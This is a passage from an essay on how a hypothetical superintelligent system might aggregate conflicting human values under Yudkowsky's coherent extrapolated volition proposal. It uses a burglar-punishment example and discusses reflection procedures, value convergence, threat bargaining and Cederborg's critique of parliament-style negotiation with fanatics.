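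Yudkowsky would have the system consider many possible courses of reflection. Suppose Ruth ends up wanting the burglar punished in 60 out of 100 of them, and Owen in 20. With so much spread and so little agreement, the system should stay out of it. If that means the system doesn't punish, and its locks leave nobody else a reason to punish the burglar, Owen gets what he wants. If it means the courts carry on as before, the burglar goes to prison and Ruth gets what she wants. Either way, staying out settles the question between them, as it would not for people choosing pizza.

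In the worst case, someone reflects carefully, makes no mistakes, and still wants others to suffer horribly. Designers could also keep trying procedures until one produced an answer they liked, which Yudkowsky calls gerrymandering. He would allow them about three attempts, with a new one only if an earlier one had failed.

### When an explanation disqualifies a wish

The third rule would count only wishes that withstand an explanation of their origin. The argument for it is strongest when the system is very powerful. If anger at cheats evolved in small groups, where an angry person could do only limited damage, our ancestors had no chance to learn what happens when a machine that could punish millions of people indefinitely acts on that anger. Under this rule, the system would ignore Ruth's wish.

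Owen's concern for his neighbours, Ruth's love for her children and the sense of fairness they both have probably also evolved because they were useful. Applying the rule to all of these would leave the system almost nothing to act on. Designers could make an exception for love and fairness, but then the outcome would depend on their reasons for the exception. Wiegman's narrower argument, which targets feelings that an act has value apart from its results, would spare more, though Faul's example of friendship suggests it may not spare enough.

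Yudkowsky rejects the idea behind this rule. He writes that everything people say about what matters has a physical explanation, and that this "in no way detracts from the force of the moral statements". In his plan, people who knew more would know how anger evolved, so the system would tell the extrapolated Ruth and see whether she still wanted the burglar to suffer. This makes debunking part of reflection, and it also protects love, since few people would stop loving their children because they had learned why parents do.

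The table shows what each rule would do with the burglar if the system considered only one of the two victims:

| Rule | Ruth's values | Owen's values |
|---|---|---|
| Act on what people want for its own sake | He suffers in proportion to his crime | He goes unpunished once homes are safe |
| Act on what people endorse after reflection | It depends on the procedure and on Ruth's ideals | He probably goes unpunished, but Owen might become retributive |
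| Ignore every wish that evolution explains | The system does almost nothing for Ruth | The system does almost nothing for Owen, who may lose even his safety |
| Ignore only retributive wishes | He goes unpunished | He goes unpunished |

### Would reflection bring people together?

The choice of procedure would matter less if every sensible procedure led people to the same values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that this is unlikely. People with very different values now agree that health and wealth are important, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology makes health and wealth plentiful, people will have to choose what to use them for, and they will disagree more. In the same way, Ruth and Owen disagree more once the new locks make prison unnecessary for safety.

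People have also done little moral reflection so far, so any agreement between them may not survive more of it. Two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Past moral progress is weak evidence that people will converge, because modern people approve of the changes that produced modern values. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some things have got worse by utilitarian standards, such as the huge rise in imprisonment.

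They consider two views of what morality is. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, careful reflection might show people whether burglars deserve to suffer. But people might not care about the answer, or might avoid learning it. If what is right depends on what each person would want after reflection, people have no obvious reason to all reflect in the same way. Ruth may give great weight to her intuition that the guilty should suffer, while Owen may prefer a simple theory in which only well-being matters. They may also disagree about how far to let reflection take them from their starting points.

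Many people wouldn't want to act on the values they would hold after reflection. In Forethought's example, a person buying a birthday present for their partner suspects that after years of ethical reflection they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, but most people in that position would still buy the present.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that people can't always defer to the selves they would become in ideal conditions, and sometimes have to decide who to be. If one course of reflection would make Ruth merciful and another would make her stern, and neither involves a mistake, the system can't discover which is the real Ruth. It could show her both and let her choose. But Yudkowsky thought a system that displayed its reasoning would harm people, because they might ask it for answers instead of working out their own philosophies.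 He preferred that it keep people's options open without arguing with them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade between people who still disagree. Two groups can sometimes use the same resources in a way that both value highly. For example, the burglar might spend a year repairing the homes he damaged and come to understand what he did. Owen would welcome the repairs, and Ruth might feel that justice had largely been done, especially if she cared about remorse as much as Bauer and Poama's participants did. She might still want the burglar to suffer, but she and Owen would have less to disagree about.

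Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover gave up resources. Forethought warns that if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the value of the future.

### A few people who want hell for others

Some people sincerely want others to suffer, so they don't need to make threats. One proposal on Arbital is to settle disagreements between extrapolated people with a kind of parliament, an idea Nick Bostrom had suggested for people unsure which ethical theory is true. Each person has a delegate, and a minority that cares strongly about an issue can use most of its influence there. Animal lovers could prevent cruelty to animals this way if nobody else gained much from the cruelty. The delegates bargain as if a random draw would settle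 any disagreement, but no draw takes place.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg points out a serious flaw in this design. He imagines a few fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates will vote for that punishment unless the other delegates agree to a lesser one, which could still be horrific. The other delegates agree, because they have to bargain as if the fanatics might win the draw.

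Yudkowsky's 2023 note on Arbital gives an example with numbers. Suppose fanatics make up 1 per cent of people. For everyone else, a good future is worth 1, an empty one 0, and hell −100. If the delegates reach no agreement, the others expect:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An empty future would be better than that, so the others should let the fanatics have all the resources in exchange for not creating hell. If hell were worth −10,000, the expected value for the others would be about −99, and they would accept any certain future slightly less bad. The fanatics could demand more if a superintelligence could create a worse hell.

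Yudkowsky accepted the objection and wrote that nobody should use a random draw as the starting point for negotiation. Removing the random draw wouldn't be enough, because, as Cederborg points out, any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. He also notes that nobody spotted the flaw for more than a decade, and he thinks successfully building the system would have been "massively worse than extinction".

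The fanatics' wish is retributive: they think heretics deserve to suffer, and they needn't enjoy cruelty to think so. In a comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg argues that this belief has recurred throughout history, and that people who sincerely try to do good can therefore be very dangerous to others. Ruth's wish, unlike theirs, has a limit. She wants one burglar to suffer a certain amount for something he did, so other people could satisfy her without giving up much. The fanatics want as much suffering as possible, for something that may have harmed nobody. But they may also believe that their punishment is proportionate, so the system can't distinguish them from Ruth just by asking whether people want proportionate punishment.

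### Leaving hostile wishes out

Cederborg proposes that the system ignore any preference about a person unless it counts as concern for her well-being or she would approve of the system considering it. The heretics wouldn't approve of the fanatics' wish, so the system would ignore it and the heretics' delegates would have nothing to fear from it. Designers could apply this rule without finding out whether the fanatics want suffering for its own sake or whether they would still want it after reflection.

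Designers might need to know more about Owen. If homes weren't yet safe, he would want the burglar in prison, and that isn't concern for the burglar's well-being either. Taken literally, the rule would exclude his wish too, along with anyone's support for locking up dangerous people against their will. Designers could reply that Owen's preference is about his neighbours and that imprisoning the burglar is only a means, but they would then have to separate ends from means after all.

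The rule could also lead the system to punish remorseful offenders and spare unrepentant ones, which is probably the reverse of what Ruth wants. An offender who felt as guilty as Moore expected might approve of the system counting Ruth's wish, while one who felt no remorse would refuse.

Ruth could object that the designers have excluded a serious moral view before asking anyone. She believes that justice sometimes requires people to suffer against their will, and many philosophers agree. Yudkowsky raises the same objection to building any right into the system, writing that "predetermining the outcome makes it a farce". Cederborg doesn't claim his rule is neutral, and he accepts that someone who hates all humans has no reason to support it. He addresses his argument to people who don't want others hurt, and who would be at risk from a system that gave them no say over wishes that concern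 them.

Counting everyone's wishes isn't neutral either. If the system gives full weight to Ruth's wish, it takes her side against the burglar, whose volition it is also supposed to extrapolate. Yudkowsky writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Arbital describes a fallback in case extrapolating everyone produced something terrible. The system would start again without the parts of people that, given unchecked power, wouldn't care about anyone else's wishes or welfare. The justification is that people who think it is fine to disregard others can't complain when others disregard them. Ruth would probably pass this filter, so her wish to see the burglar suffer would still count.

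A narrower restriction might be fairer to Ruth. The system could consider a wish for punishment only if the offender accepted the rule he broke, and it could set a maximum punishment. Most burglars don't want others to steal from them, so they accept the rule against stealing, whereas heretics don't accept a rule against heresy. Ruth would lose little, since retributivists already oppose punishing the innocent and disproportionate punishment. But a burglar who sincerely rejected private property would escape punishment, and somebody would have to choose the maximum.

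These restrictions are similar to legal rights, which have a mixed record. In a discussion of *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one participant defends universal rights, the rule of law and the separation of powers as the best protection against fanatics, while critics point out that states claiming to hold these principles have supported mass killings. A superintelligence might enforce rights more reliably than governments do, including badly chosen ones.

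Yudkowsky expected the extrapolated people to write their own bill of rights, which would spare the designers from choosing one. This would work only if the system protected people while they wrote the bill. If the delegates bargained under the rules Cederborg criticised, the fanatics could demand concessions before anyone else had any rights.
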